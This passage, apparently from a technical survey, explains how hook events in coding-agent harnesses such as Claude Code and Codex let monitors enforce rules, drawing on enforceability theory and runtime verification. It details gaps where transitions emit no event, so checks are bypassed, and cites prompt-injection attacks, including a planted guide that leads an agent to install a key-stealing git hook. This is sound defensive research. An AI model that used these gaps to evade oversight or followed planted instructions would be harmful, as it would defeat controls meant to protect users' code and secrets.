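| t5: the tool returns a result or an error | `PostToolUse` or `PostToolUseFailure`, then `PostToolBatch` | Only the next model call |
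| t6: the turn ends | `Stop` | Yes, which makes the agent continue |
| t7: summarizing begins | `PreCompact` | Yes |
| t8: the summary is ready | `PostCompact`, `SessionStart` | No |
| t9: the user exits | `SessionEnd` | No |
| t10: the model service fails | `StopFailure` | No |

The bug fix from the first section produces at least 16 events: `SessionStart`, `UserPromptSubmit`, three events for each of the four tool calls, `Stop` and `SessionEnd`. If the tests had failed, the event after `npm test` would have been `PostToolUseFailure` instead of `PostToolUse`.

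No event lets a check block transitions t2, t4, t8, t9 or t10. This doesn't weaken rules against particular actions, because none of these transitions starts a tool, but it does weaken rules about how the agent finishes. For example, a developer might use `Stop` to require a final test run. If the model service fails, the turn ends through t10 and `StopFailure` occurs instead of `Stop`. A check at `StopFailure` cannot make the agent continue.

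The event on t4, `PermissionDenied`, occurs only in auto mode, in which a classifier usually decides on tool calls in place of the user. It does not occur when the user, a permission rule, or a check at `PreToolUse` refuses a call, so a monitor that relied on this event alone would undercount refusals.

The eleventh transition, in which the user interrupts a running tool, has no event of its own and does not trigger `Stop`. If the user interrupts a deployment, a monitor should not treat a missing success event as proof that nothing went live.

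Fourteen of the 33 events appear in this table. Three more, `SubagentStart`, `SubagentStop` and `TeammateIdle`, mark similar points in the loops of other agents. The remaining 16 match no transition, mostly because they concern things the table leaves out, such as files, settings and the choice of model.

Claude Code detects `FileChanged` events by watching the disk, so they occur whichever program altered the file, even one unrelated to the agent. A check on this event could notice a change to auth.ts that no editing tool had made. But the check runs after the change, cannot undo it, and covers only the files that the developer has chosen to watch. A `PreToolUse` check runs early enough to block an action, but it covers only tool calls.

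Some rules require a larger state machine. Suppose a company allows deployments only while a particular model is in use. The control state then has to include the current model, and each change of model becomes a transition. Claude Code's `PreModelSwitch` event lets a check block a change that the user or a connected program requests. If the harness changes the model by itself, for example because the usual one is unavailable, only `PostModelSwitch` occurs, after the change. When a fallback model from a configured list serves a single turn, neither event occurs. Premise 2 is therefore false for the larger machine.

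### The same names in other products

In May 2026, OpenAI documented ten hook events for Codex CLI, and Claude Code also uses all ten names. The table compares them with the events in two versions of Claude Code.

| | Claude Code, October 2025 | Codex CLI, May 2026 | Claude Code, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of events | 9 | 10 | 33 |
| Tools covered by `PreToolUse` | Shell commands, file and web tools, subagents and MCP tools, among others | Simple shell commands, file edits and MCP tools | Every tool except one that ends the conversation |
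| Powers before a tool call | Allow, deny, ask the user | Deny, rewrite, add context | Allow, deny, ask the user, postpone, rewrite |
| Event after a failed shell command | None listed | `PostToolUse` | `PostToolUseFailure` |
| Where a check runs | In an external command | In an external command | In an external command, a web service, an MCP tool or a model, or inside the harness as a plugin function |

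Events that share a name can differ in ways that matter to a check. In the May version of Codex, `PreToolUse` did not cover web searches, and it covered only some shell commands because its support for a newer way of running them was incomplete. Some moves from GATE to TOOL in the state table therefore had no event.

In Claude Code, `PostToolUse` occurs only when a tool succeeds, but in Codex it also occurred after shell commands that ended with an error. A monitor that treats `PostToolUse` for `npm test` as proof that the tests passed would be correct in Claude Code, but in Codex it would have accepted a failed test run and allowed the deployment. To be safe in both, the monitor has to check the test result that comes with the event.

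A verdict that one agent supports may also be unsupported in another. A check in Claude Code can return "ask", which passes the decision to the user. The May version of Codex recognized this verdict but did not support it, so it reported an error and ran the tool anyway. Codex did let a check at `PostCompact` stop the agent from continuing after a summary, which Claude Code still does not allow.

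Most of these checks are separate programs that start anew for each event, so a monitor has to keep its record in a file or in a long-running service. A function inside the harness can keep the record in memory, but a fault in the function may also disrupt the harness. According to Hugging Face's *Context Course documentation*, OpenCode takes this approach, with hooks written as typed functions in its plugin system. Claude Code also allows it, through plugins that register JavaScript functions.

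Some harnesses have no hook events. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses, including a circulated copy of Claude Code's. The smallest, mini-swe-agent, has about 100 lines of code, and developers extend it by substituting their own Python components. To add a check, a developer has to write it into the loop, which is not hard in a program that small.

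### How much agreement between vendors shows

The products have nevertheless become more alike. Barbaste and colleagues compared eight of the harnesses they studied with versions from one quarter earlier and found "convergence becoming imitation". Codex had copied Claude Code's hook vocabulary word for word and added a tool for importing its sessions and settings. OpenHands had added support for Claude Code's plugin format. Codex also sets two environment variables whose names begin with "CLAUDE" so that existing plugins keep working.

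Other vendors have done much the same. GitHub's agent Copilot has an event called `postToolUse` and accepts `PostToolUse` as an alias, according to its *hooks reference*. Snowflake, a data-platform company, uses at least ten of Claude Code's event names and many of the same input fields in its software kit for building agents.

This makes checks easier to write and to move. The most widely shared events, `UserPromptSubmit`, `PreToolUse`, `PostToolUse` and `Stop`, correspond to t1, t3, t5 and t6, which any loop that takes prompts, runs tools and finishes needs. The online guide Agentic Software Engineering finds that five of the dozens of available events cover most of what its writers need. All nine events that Claude Code had in October 2025 still exist under the same names, so a rule that depends only on them has a good chance of surviving an upgrade.

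The agents' hooks differ more in the details. According to the same guide, a project using several agents would have to maintain a separate version of its hooks for each. Cursor, for instance, has an event for shell commands, `beforeShellExecution`. agent-hooks-bridge, an open-source adapter, translates one check into the formats of several agents. But when a check for Codex returns rewritten arguments, the adapter gives a warning and drops them. If the check approved the call only because it had made the arguments safe, the approval would then apply to the original arguments. OpenAI's reference from May 2026 describes rewriting as supported, so the limitation was in the adapter.

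Agreement between vendors also doesn't show that the shared list of events is complete. It would be some evidence that they had found all the important places if several vendors had each worked through their own code and arrived at the same events. But Codex copied its list, so it has the same omissions as the original. Until August 2026, for example, neither Codex nor Claude Code had an event for a user interruption.

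### How the lists grew

Anthropic listed nine events in the Claude Code reference of October 2025: `SessionStart`, `SessionEnd`, `UserPromptSubmit`, `PreToolUse`, `PostToolUse`, `Notification`, `Stop`, `SubagentStop` and `PreCompact`. By around April 2026 there were 27, according to y-agent's *Hooks & Lifecycle Events*, a guide to the harness's source code. By late November there were 33.

In October 2025, no event covered t2, t4, t10 or the half of t5 in which a tool fails. A monitor had to infer a failed test run from the absence of a success event. Anthropic has since added 24 events. Seven belong to the ten transitions and close all of these gaps except t2 and most of t4. Two belong to the loops of other agents, and the other 15 match no transition. We would expect a different mix if Anthropic had been working through a table of transitions to complete its coverage.

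Existing events changed as well. In October 2025, a check at `PreCompact` could not prevent a summary, but now it can. Claude Code also used to copy its hook settings at startup, and edits to the settings file during a session took effect only after the user had reviewed them. It now normally applies such edits automatically, though a check at the new `ConfigChange` event can reject them. An engineer whose argument relied on the old behavior would have to revise that argument, although `PreToolUse` still has the same name and occurs at the same point.

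Codex's hooks changed more drastically. When they first appeared in March 2026, they covered only the start of a session, the submission of a prompt and the end of a turn (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Hooks Deep Dive*). No event fired before a tool call, so nothing could trigger a check before a deployment. Codex later added events before and after tool calls, at first only for shell commands, and extended them to file edits and MCP tools in April (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Hooks Graduate to Stable*).

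In the weeks before that April release, a correct monitor could give the wrong answer. Suppose the agent edits auth.ts, runs the tests successfully, edits the file again and proposes a deployment. The monitor receives events for the test run and the deployment command but not for the two edits. Its record shows passing tests and no later edit, so it allows the deployment of an untested version. Premise 2 fails because the second edit is a transition that matters to the rule but has no event. The rule itself is correct, the check runs before the deployment, and a refusal would have been binding.

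User interruption was another silent transition. In earlier versions of Codex, a turn that the user cancelled with Escape left the loop by a separate route that skipped the `Stop` hooks, so external programs that displayed whether the agent was working had no reliable signal that it had stopped. *Codex CLI v0.150.0* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI added an `Interrupt` event on August 26, after the problem was raised in the project's public issue tracker. It was the twelfth event, and it covers only the main agent. *Interrupt Hooks in Codex CLI v0.150.0* (Vaughan, 2026) notes that OpenAI's hooks reference still listed only eleven events a day later.

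In Claude Code, the model can start a stored procedure, called a skill, through a tool call, which `PreToolUse` covers. A user can start the same skill without a tool call by typing its name. The newer `UserPromptExpansion` event covers that case.

In both cases the vendor added an event because a known use required it. This is a sensible way to develop a product, and the resulting events work well for formatting files, sending notifications and loading project information. But gaps that nobody has noticed remain.

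A vendor's reference explains when each event occurs. To establish Premise 2, an engineer has to start instead from each transition that matters to the rule and find its event. For Codex, the engineer can do this in the public source code. For Claude Code, tests can supplement the documentation, but although they can reveal a missing event, they can't prove that none is missing.

The result applies to one version of one product. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 0.169.1 of Codex on November 18, twelve weeks after version 0.150.0 introduced `Interrupt`. An upgrade can add a tool, a route to an existing tool or a new kind of subagent without adding a corresponding event. A team that relies on a check for deployments should pin its harness version and recheck the transitions before upgrading.

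## Which rules a check can enforce by watching events

Checks could not enforce every rule even if a harness emitted an event at every transition. Premise 3 holds only for some rules, and theorems that predate language model agents establish which ones.

### Rules that a refusal can protect

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that follow a program's steps and halt the program when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far and of the one about to happen. It has no information about what the program would do later, or what it would have done with other inputs. Schneider derived three conditions that any rule enforced in this way must meet:

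- The rule judges each trace on its own, without comparing it with other traces.
- Once a finite trace breaks the rule, no continuation repairs it. The program might stop at that point, so the monitor cannot count on a later repair.
- Every violation appears after a finite number of events.

A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property. Stated as one definition, a set P of permitted traces is a safety property if

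> for every trace outside P, some finite beginning of it has no continuation inside P.

A check can enforce the deployment rule by watching events. An agent that deploys an untested edit has broken the rule by that moment, whatever it does afterwards.

A monitor can also enforce a stricter safety property in place of the intended one, but it will then refuse some acceptable actions. Several monitors running side by side enforce all of their rules, so a team can write one small check for deployments and another for sensitive files instead of a single large one.

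Schneider enforces such a rule with a security automaton, which works like a finite state machine but may have infinitely many states. It rejects a trace as soon as it has no transition for the next event. In Schneider's example, a program may not send messages after reading a file. When the program reads a file, the automaton moves from its starting state, "no file read", to "file read", which has no transition for sending.

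An automaton for the deployment rule also needs two states. Events that the table omits leave the state unchanged.

| State | Edit | Tests pass | Tests fail | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNTESTED (start) | UNTESTED | TESTED | UNTESTED | No transition |
| TESTED | UNTESTED | TESTED | UNTESTED | TESTED |

It accepts this trace, shown with the state after each event:

> edit (UNTESTED), tests pass (TESTED), deployment (TESTED)

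It refuses the last event of this one:

> edit (UNTESTED), tests pass (TESTED), edit (UNTESTED), deployment (no transition)

The automaton is slightly stricter than the rule. If the tests pass and then fail on a second run with no edit in between, the rule as worded still allows a deployment, but the automaton does not. The table is also correct only if tools run one at a time. If an edit can happen while the tests are running, a pass may apply to the code as it was before the edit, so the automaton would have to record when each test run began.

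Schneider's monitor halts the whole program, whereas a coding agent's check usually refuses one call and lets the loop continue. Ray (2026) proves a matching result for this case in *What Can Be Enforced?*. Ray's gate allows, blocks or replaces each action before it takes effect. It must be sound, so that no sequence of proposals leads to a violation, and transparent, so that it never blocks or alters anything in a run that would have complied anyway. A gate can be both for a given rule exactly when the rule is a safety property, the rule permits at least one run, and the gate's automaton can recognize the beginnings of runs that the rule permits.

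For one direction of the proof, the gate follows the given automaton and blocks every action that has no transition from the current state. A blocked action has no outside effect, so the automaton stays in that state. For the other direction, suppose the rule is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden run whose every beginning could still be extended into an allowed run. A transparent gate must allow each step of that run, so it allows the whole run. Ray shows that letting the gate replace actions, for example by rewriting a call, does not change which rules it can enforce.

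Ray's automata can hold counters, for example one per recipient to cap the money an agent transfers in a day. This lets them handle rules like the one that matches deployments to approvals, which no finite state machine can. But counters make rules harder to examine for mistakes. A developer might want a tool that detects whether a rule can ever block anything, but Ray proves that no algorithm can decide this for all rules with two counters that go up and down and trigger on zero. If counters only go up and the rule compares them only with fixed limits, an algorithm exists, although it may be slow. Spending caps and rate limits meet these conditions.

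### Rules about what must eventually happen

A check can never refuse an action for breaking the rule that every edit must eventually be tested. If the agent edits auth.ts and then reads fifty files without running the tests, it hasn't yet broken the rule, because it could still run them next. The same is true after any finite trace. This rule is a liveness property, meaning that every finite trace can be continued in a way that satisfies it.

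A developer can instead require that the agent's turn not end while an edit is untested. Every violation is a finite trace that finishes with the end of the turn, so the rule is a safety property. Its automaton needs two states, "edit pending" and "nothing pending". An edit leads to the first and a test run leads to the second. There is no transition for ending the turn from "edit pending". In Claude Code, this check belongs at the `Stop` hook.

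The new rule does not make the tests run, because the agent may keep reading files or trying to end its turn without ever proposing `npm test`. Schneider describes the same gap in a rule for online sellers. After a customer pays, the automaton forbids the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but the seller can still do nothing. The new rule also covers only turns that end normally, because no check can block a service failure or a user interruption.

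Adding a deadline brings the rule closer to the original. "At most 20 tool calls between an edit and the next test run" is a safety property, and a check can enforce it by refusing the 21st call unless it runs the tests. "At most ten minutes" is also a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it, because a monitor cannot stop time from passing. Schneider uses such a time limit to show that some safety properties are unenforceable.

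### Holding actions back

A monitor that can delay actions can enforce some rules that a monitor limited to refusing them cannot. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, describe the edit automaton, which can suppress a program's action or insert an action into the output. It can delay an action by suppressing it, letting the program continue as if the action had happened, and inserting it once the trace has become acceptable. Databases handle transactions similarly.

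Suppose a monitor keeps every edit in a private copy of the project until the agent has run the tests on that copy:

| The agent's action | What reaches the shared project |
|---|---|
| Edits auth.ts | Nothing |
| Edits a second file | Nothing |
| Runs the tests | Both edits, with the test run on record |

No untested edit reaches the shared project, because edits stay in the copy until the agent runs the tests. The monitor therefore enforces "every edit eventually gets a test" for the shared project, even if the agent never runs them. It could not do this just by refusing actions.

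Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce every renewal property, provided that the empty trace is valid and a program can decide whether any finite trace is valid. A rule is a renewal property if an infinite trace satisfies it exactly when infinitely many of the trace's finite beginnings do. All safety properties and some liveness properties are renewal properties. The rule about edits is one if a single test run covers all the edits before it, because each test run then completes another valid beginning.

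The rule stops qualifying if each file has its own test and the agent always edits the next file before testing the previous one. Each edit eventually gets its test, but some file is always untested, so a monitor that preserves the order of actions would never release anything. Ligatti and colleagues give the same example with resources that a program opens and closes.

A monitor also cannot delay some actions. For example, it cannot pretend to send an email and then examine how the agent handles the reply, because no reply comes until the email is sent. It may also be unable to insert an action later, for instance because it lacks a secret key. Ray gives the example of a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but a gate that must decide immediately either allows a payment that may never be confirmed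 or blocks one that would have been confirmed.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents. Its monitor runs outside the agent's virtual machine and can release, refuse or defer each effect. It keeps deferred file changes in a separate file-system layer. It defers a network request if the agent can continue with a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real reply, the monitor has to decide whether to allow the request before sending it.

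In their example, a web guide leads the agent to install a script that Git, a version control program, runs before each saved change. Many projects use such scripts, so the monitor has no clear reason to refuse the installation and defers it. When the agent later saves a change, the script tries to send the user's private key to an outside server. The monitor refuses that request and, because of this evidence, discards the script before it reaches the real project.

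KAIROS releases an effect directly if the values that control it, such as a recipient's address, come from trusted sources and the destination may receive the data. It refuses whatever an explicit rule forbids and defers the rest to a second language model or a person. The monitor therefore guarantees that nothing irreversible happens before a decision, but the decision may be wrong.

Hempel and colleagues tested KAIROS's decisions on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text tries to redirect an agent. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, KAIROS reduced the attackers' success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. Without attacks, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks with KAIROS and 82.7% without it. A strict version, which refused everything KAIROS would have deferred, stopped about as many attacks, but the agent completed only 42.7% of the tasks. The strict version removed both the delay and the second model,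 so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. Because AgentDojo simulates its tools, the tests used an adapter instead of the virtual machine.

Holding effects disrupts long tasks more, because later steps depend on earlier ones. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, attack success fell from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 55.5% to 37.1%. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their success rate, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%. KAIROS can discard a file change but cannot remove it from the model's conversation, so it has to tell the agent that the change never happened.

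### Events that a monitor can only observe

The example of the clock shows that a monitor needs power over the particular event that would break the rule. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, build this into the theory by dividing events into controllable ones, which a monitor can prevent, and ones it can only observe. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. A monitor can enforce this because it can refuse the login.
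- The system must deliver whatever a user requests within three time units. A monitor cannot enforce this because the passage of time causes the violation.

For an agent, "no new deployment within ten minutes of a failed one" is like the login rule, and "tests within ten minutes of an edit" is like the delivery rule.

Basin and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold. Only a controllable event can complete a violation, a program can decide whether a finite trace can still satisfy the rule, and the rule allows the empty trace. Schneider's conditions were necessary but not sufficient. The three conditions apply to monitors that halt a system, but the paper also describes a variant in which the system requests permission and tries something else after a refusal, as coding agents do.

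The transitions of the agent loop divide as follows.

| Kind | Transitions |
|---|---|
| Controllable | t1 (accepting a prompt), t3 (running a tool), t6 (ending the turn), t7 (starting a summary) |
| Only observable | t2 (a proposal arrives), t5 (a tool returns), t8 (a summary arrives), t9 (the user exits), t10 (the model service fails), a user interruption |

The remaining transition, t4, is the refusal itself. The harness carries out the controllable steps and can decline to do so. A vendor may still prevent checks from refusing one of these steps, as Anthropic did for t7 in October 2025, but a later version can allow it. No update can let a check refuse a crash or a failed test. A check also cannot stop the model from proposing a deployment, though it can stop the harness from running it.

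If a rule is written as a small automaton, an engineer can tell whether it is enforceable by looking for missing transitions. The deployment automaton is missing transitions only for deployments, which a check can refuse, so the rule is enforceable. An automaton for "the tests never fail" would be missing a transition for a failing test, which a check can only observe, so that rule is not enforceable. Basin and colleagues show that a program can decide whether any rule written as a finite automaton is enforceable, though it may take very long. No program can do this for every rule written as a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack.

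An unenforceable rule may have a stricter version that is enforceable. Suppose a company allows at most five failed test runs in a session. A check cannot block the sixth failure itself, but after five failures it can block all further test runs, including those that would have passed.

The control engineers Ramadge and Wonham developed a general theory of such early refusals in the 1980s for factories and other machinery. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) restates its central theorem. A supervisor, a monitor that decides what may happen next, can produce exactly a given set of runs under two conditions. No uncontrollable event may lead out of the set, and the supervisor must never need to decide differently after two histories that look the same to it. An interruption that produces no event can break the second condition. For example, if the company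 allows only one deployment at a time, the supervisor must permit another after a deployment is cancelled but not while one is running, and it cannot distinguish these cases if the cancellation produces no event.

### Computing in advance what to refuse

Gu and Zhu use this theory to calculate which moves an agent's harness should refuse. An engineer lists the reachable states, marks some as forbidden and some as finished, and labels each transition as controllable or uncontrollable. The calculation then has two parts.

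It begins with W₀, all reachable states except the forbidden ones, and repeats one step:

> Wⱼ₊₁ = Wⱼ without the states from which an uncontrollable event leads outside Wⱼ

Removing one state can mean that others must be removed too, so the calculation continues until a round removes nothing. The remaining states are the fixed point. No uncontrollable event can lead from them to a forbidden state, so the supervisor only has to refuse controllable moves that leave the set.

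This is not enough, because a supervisor that refuses everything may be safe but never let the agent finish a task. The second part therefore removes every state from which the agent can no longer reach a finished state. Removing these states may create new uncontrollable routes out of the set, so the engineer alternates the two kinds of removal until neither changes anything. If the start state remains, a suitable supervisor exists. It allows every controllable move that stays within the remaining states, and any other supervisor that is safe and lets runs finish must refuse at least as much. The engineer does all this before the agent starts, and during a run the supervisor only looks up the current state in a table.

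Gu and Zhu try the method on an agent that releases software. The agent plans a patch, runs tests and a security scan, obtains a human approval and starts a rollout. An incident can freeze all releases at any time, and no new version may go live during a freeze. Once a rollout has started, the deployment system completes it without asking the harness again. The part of the calculation that concerns the rollout goes like this:

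| Round | Removed state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | New version went live during a freeze | Forbidden |
| 1 | Rollout under way during a freeze | The rollout may complete |
| 2 | Rollout under way, no freeze | An incident may start a freeze |

Starting a rollout now leads to a removed state, so a safe supervisor must refuse to start one and can never allow a deployment in this design. If the human's decision and the test verdict are also uncontrollable, only the finished states remain. Because the start state has been removed, no supervisor can both be safe and let every run finish.

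They solve this by changing the deployment system so that the rollout first places the new version in a staging area and a separate step publishes it. If a freeze begins between the two steps, the supervisor blocks publishing until the freeze ends. The redesigned model has 32 reachable states, and the calculation removes only the two forbidden ones. In the bug fix from the first section, `npm run deploy` may stage and publish in one call. A check before that call cannot prevent publishing if a freeze begins partway through, so the developer would have to split the command in two.

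The result depends on correct labels. When Gu and Zhu assumed that the supervisor could stop a rollout from completing, a one-step design with ways to abandon a rollout and end a freeze passed the calculation. If the real deployment system did not allow the supervisor to do this, the proof would hold only for the model. The safety result also applies to the running system only under four assumptions about how accurately the model tracks it.

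Gu and Zhu also simulated planted instructions to deploy immediately. Their harness never allowed a deployment without approval, however often the instructions appeared. A filter that looked only for malicious instructions let through unapproved deployments in about 15% of runs even when no instructions were planted, because the simulated agent sometimes proposed deploying too early on its own. The simulated agent was a short script, so the simulation confirms the logic of the rules but does not measure how often a real model makes such proposals.

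### What refusals cost

A factory machine does not move when the supervisor disables it, but an agent receives a refusal as an error message and may propose again. Each new proposal requires another model call. Gu and Zhu show that the most permissive safe supervisor can therefore be more expensive than a stricter one.

Their example has a start, a room and a goal. From the start, the agent proposes to enter the room with probability *a* and otherwise goes directly to the goal. The room is safe, but inside it the agent proposes a forbidden action with probability *b*, perhaps because of a planted instruction, and otherwise leaves for the goal. The permissive supervisor lets the agent enter and refuses only the forbidden action, while a stricter one refuses entry. The expected numbers of model calls are

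> permissive: 1 + a / (1 − b)
>
> stricter: 1 / (1 − a)

If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.99, the agent needs 51 calls on average under the permissive supervisor and 2 under the stricter one. As *b* approaches 1, the ratio of the first average to the second grows without limit. With a budget of ten calls, the agent would fail to finish in about 46% of runs under the permissive supervisor and 0.1% under the stricter one. But if *a* is 0.99 and *b* is 0.01, the agent needs 2 calls on average under the permissive supervisor and 100 under the stricter one.

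The better choice thus depends on how the agent tends to behave, which the developer has to estimate. Gu and Zhu give a method that uses this estimate to find the safe supervisor expected to waste the fewest calls. The method only adds refusals to the permissive supervisor, so a wrong estimate can waste calls but cannot make the system unsafe. In the release example, the agent may request deployment after the tests have run but before the scan has. If the probability of such a request exceeds 43/60, or about 72%, making the agent run the scan first wastes fewer calls. At 90%, it reduces the extra refusals from 4.4 to 1.2 per run.

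These figures assume that the agent makes the same kinds of proposals after a refusal as before, but real models often adapt. In the YUL experiments, most agents corrected an outdated package version once the refusal message included the right one, so refusals that include a reason should lead to fewer retries than the formulas predict.

Adaptation can also cause harm. Ray ran an agent on 389 attack cases with and without a gate controlled by a small language model. The gate prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when the gate was present. In a set of 949 cases, the same gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 by blocking 78% of the agent's calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A developer who tests a check only on recorded runs would miss such effects, because recordings don't show what the agent does after a refusal.

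### Rules that compare several runs

Refusals can also reveal information. Gu and Zhu note that a planted instruction could make an agent attempt a protected action, infer something from the refusal and pass it on in a permitted call. No monitor can enforce rules against such leaks exactly by watching one run.

Suppose an agent reads a confidential list of security holes and then writes a public release note that recommends updating today. The note quotes nothing from the list. Whether the list influenced it depends on what the agent would have written if the list had been empty, and the trace does not contain that. The strict form of the rule is called noninterference:

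> any two runs with the same public inputs have the same public outputs, whatever their secret inputs.

Schneider used information flow as an example of a policy that is not a property of single runs. Computer scientists now call rules that relate several runs hyperproperties. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies the idea to rules about the purposes for which an agent may use what it reads. It argues that a system with only one possible run satisfies such a rule automatically, because there is no other run whose outputs could differ. Any run could come from such a system, so no run is a violation on its own, and a monitor that rejects one may be rejecting a system that complies.

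Developers can enforce a stricter rule about single traces instead. Taint tracking labels data from a secret source and blocks any labeled value that is about to reach a public output. According to *Local Allow, Global Deny*, this catches direct copying but raises some false alarms, and it misses cases where the secret only affects which action the agent chooses. Tracking those choices as well would block nearly every disclosure after the agent has read something it was not authorized to use. Similarly, Schneider's automaton that forbids messages after a file read prevents the file from influencing later messages, but it also blocks harmless ones.

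Another approach is to run the agent again with a different secret and compare the results. A model's output can vary even when its input does not, so one difference between two runs is weak evidence that the secret caused it. For this reason, *The Oversight Gap* (2026), which studies monitors that compare pairs of runs, uses probability distributions. The extra runs also need a copy of the environment, because actions such as deploying to customers can't be repeated for a comparison.

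For some hyperproperties, observing even many runs is not enough to tell whether a system complies. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) gives the example of a rule that every run must look, to an outsider, like some run that started from a public state. A monitor cannot report a violation when a run has no match yet, because a matching run may still occur, and it cannot report that the rule is satisfied when every run so far has a match, because the next one may not. A verdict would require knowing which runs the system can produce, and an agent's possible runs depend on its model.

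## Monitors for rules about order, tested on AI agents

Runtime verification means checking a program's events against a formal rule, while the program runs or afterwards from a record. Since 2025, researchers have applied it to agents' tool calls, mostly for rules about order, such as "identify the customer before opening an order". Their experiments put premise 3 into practice with real models. They also measure whether an agent still finishes its task when a monitor refuses some of its calls, which the theorems do not cover. All the experiments assume that every relevant event reaches the monitor.

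### The deployment rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic is ordinary logic with added operators for order in time. Its formulas use propositions that are true or false at each event. The deployment rule needs three: *edit*, *pass* (the tests pass) and *deploy*. Three operators are enough to connect them:

- always A: A is true at this event and at every later one.
- before A: A was true at some earlier event.
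- A until B: A stays true until B happens. If B never happens, A must stay true to the end.

With an arrow for "if ... then", here are two ways to require a test before a deployment:

> always (deploy → before pass)
>
> (not deploy) until pass

The two formulas are equivalent, and both are too weak. One passing test permits every later deployment, including the deployment of code that the agent has edited since. The requirement has to start again at each edit:

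> ((not deploy) until pass) and always (edit → ((not deploy) until pass))

A program can convert such a formula into a finite automaton. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a system, ContrAgent, that does this during the run by working out after each event what remains of the rule. If N stands for "(not deploy) until pass" and K for "always (edit → N)", the full rule is "N and K", and it changes as follows.

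| What remains of the rule | After an edit | After a pass | After a deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| N and K | N and K | K | False |
| K | N and K | K | K |

Only two formulas ever occur besides "false", so they serve as the automaton's states. They match the states UNTESTED and TESTED in the previous section, except that a failing test changes nothing here. "False" means the agent has broken the rule and no later event can repair it.

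### Verdicts on an unfinished run

After each event, a monitor gives one of three verdicts. The rule is satisfied if every possible continuation obeys it, violated if none does, and undecided otherwise. N by itself can receive all three verdicts. It is undecided after an edit, satisfied for good once the tests pass, and violated if a deployment comes first. The full rule can never be satisfied during a run, because the agent could always make another edit and deploy it untested. A check must therefore allow calls that leave the verdict undecided. It provisionally adds the proposed call to the trace and refuses the call if the verdict would become "violated".

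The monitor must then leave the refused call out of the history it uses to check later calls. If it recorded the deployment as an event, the rule would stay violated, and the monitor would refuse every later call. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) separates attempts from effects for this reason. A log for auditors should keep the refused attempt, but the monitor should check each new call only against actions that took place. Resetting the monitor after a refusal would be a mistake, because it could also erase the record of an approval or its withdrawal.

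A rule such as "every edit eventually gets a test" stays undecided while any edit is still waiting for its test, so the verdict has to come at the end of the session. ContrAgent reminds the agent of any unfinished duty when the session is about to end, and reports a violation if the duty remains undone. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) similarly enforces only the rules that can be broken before a trace ends, and scores the others afterwards.

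### Data, time and text

If a rule uses a single proposition *approved*, an approval for one payment would permit a transfer to anyone. First-order temporal logic avoids this by using variables, as in "for every payee p, a transfer to p needs an earlier approval for p". In AgentLTL, the variables range over values found in the trace, so a developer can require the agent to close every file it opens. The language cannot express hyperproperties, such as a rule that parallel tool calls must not interfere.

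Metric temporal logic adds clock times to rules about order. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that an agent may export data only with consent from the last 24 hours. MonPoly, an existing monitoring program, accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one after 48 hours. The researchers wrote the logs for this test themselves because the three collections of agent runs they examined for attacks and unsafe behavior don't record times.

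Some rules depend on facts that no event contains. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C, a system that lets a rule query the data behind the tools. For example, a rule can require that before a shop's agent opens an order, it has looked up the customer and that customer owns the order.

Rules about the content of a text need another kind of program. Ferrando combines a temporal monitor with a short program that checks a report's destination and whether it contains a secret. In scripted runs with 34 tool decisions, six of them unsafe, each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through. Together they stopped all six without blocking a safe one. Ferrando designed the cases to need both monitors, so the runs show that the combination works but don't measure how often such cases arise.

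### Replays of recorded runs

Researchers can replay recorded runs under many different rules without paying to run a model, but a replay cannot show how an agent would have responded to a refusal.

Kekatos and colleagues replayed runs from AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, and from STAC, a set of attacks that combine harmless-looking calls into a harmful sequence. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one type of action: deleting things, disabling protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing devices or settings. The AgentDojo runs in the table come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

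| Recorded runs | Runs in which a rule fired |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, no attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |

MonPoly and two other monitoring programs, one of which has a computer-checked proof of correctness, each flagged 347 STAC attacks, so the false alarms were probably not caused by a software fault. They occur because each AgentDojo run contains only one user message. The user never has a chance to approve anything, so the rules fire on every action of the five types. A list of forbidden tools would have given the same results. In the banking tasks, where moving money is the normal job, the rules fired on 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of ordinary runs.

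Approvals are common in other settings. The same researchers examined 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and found that the user gave explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of them. Approval rules would therefore have permissions to check for, but τ-bench contains no attacks to test the rules against.

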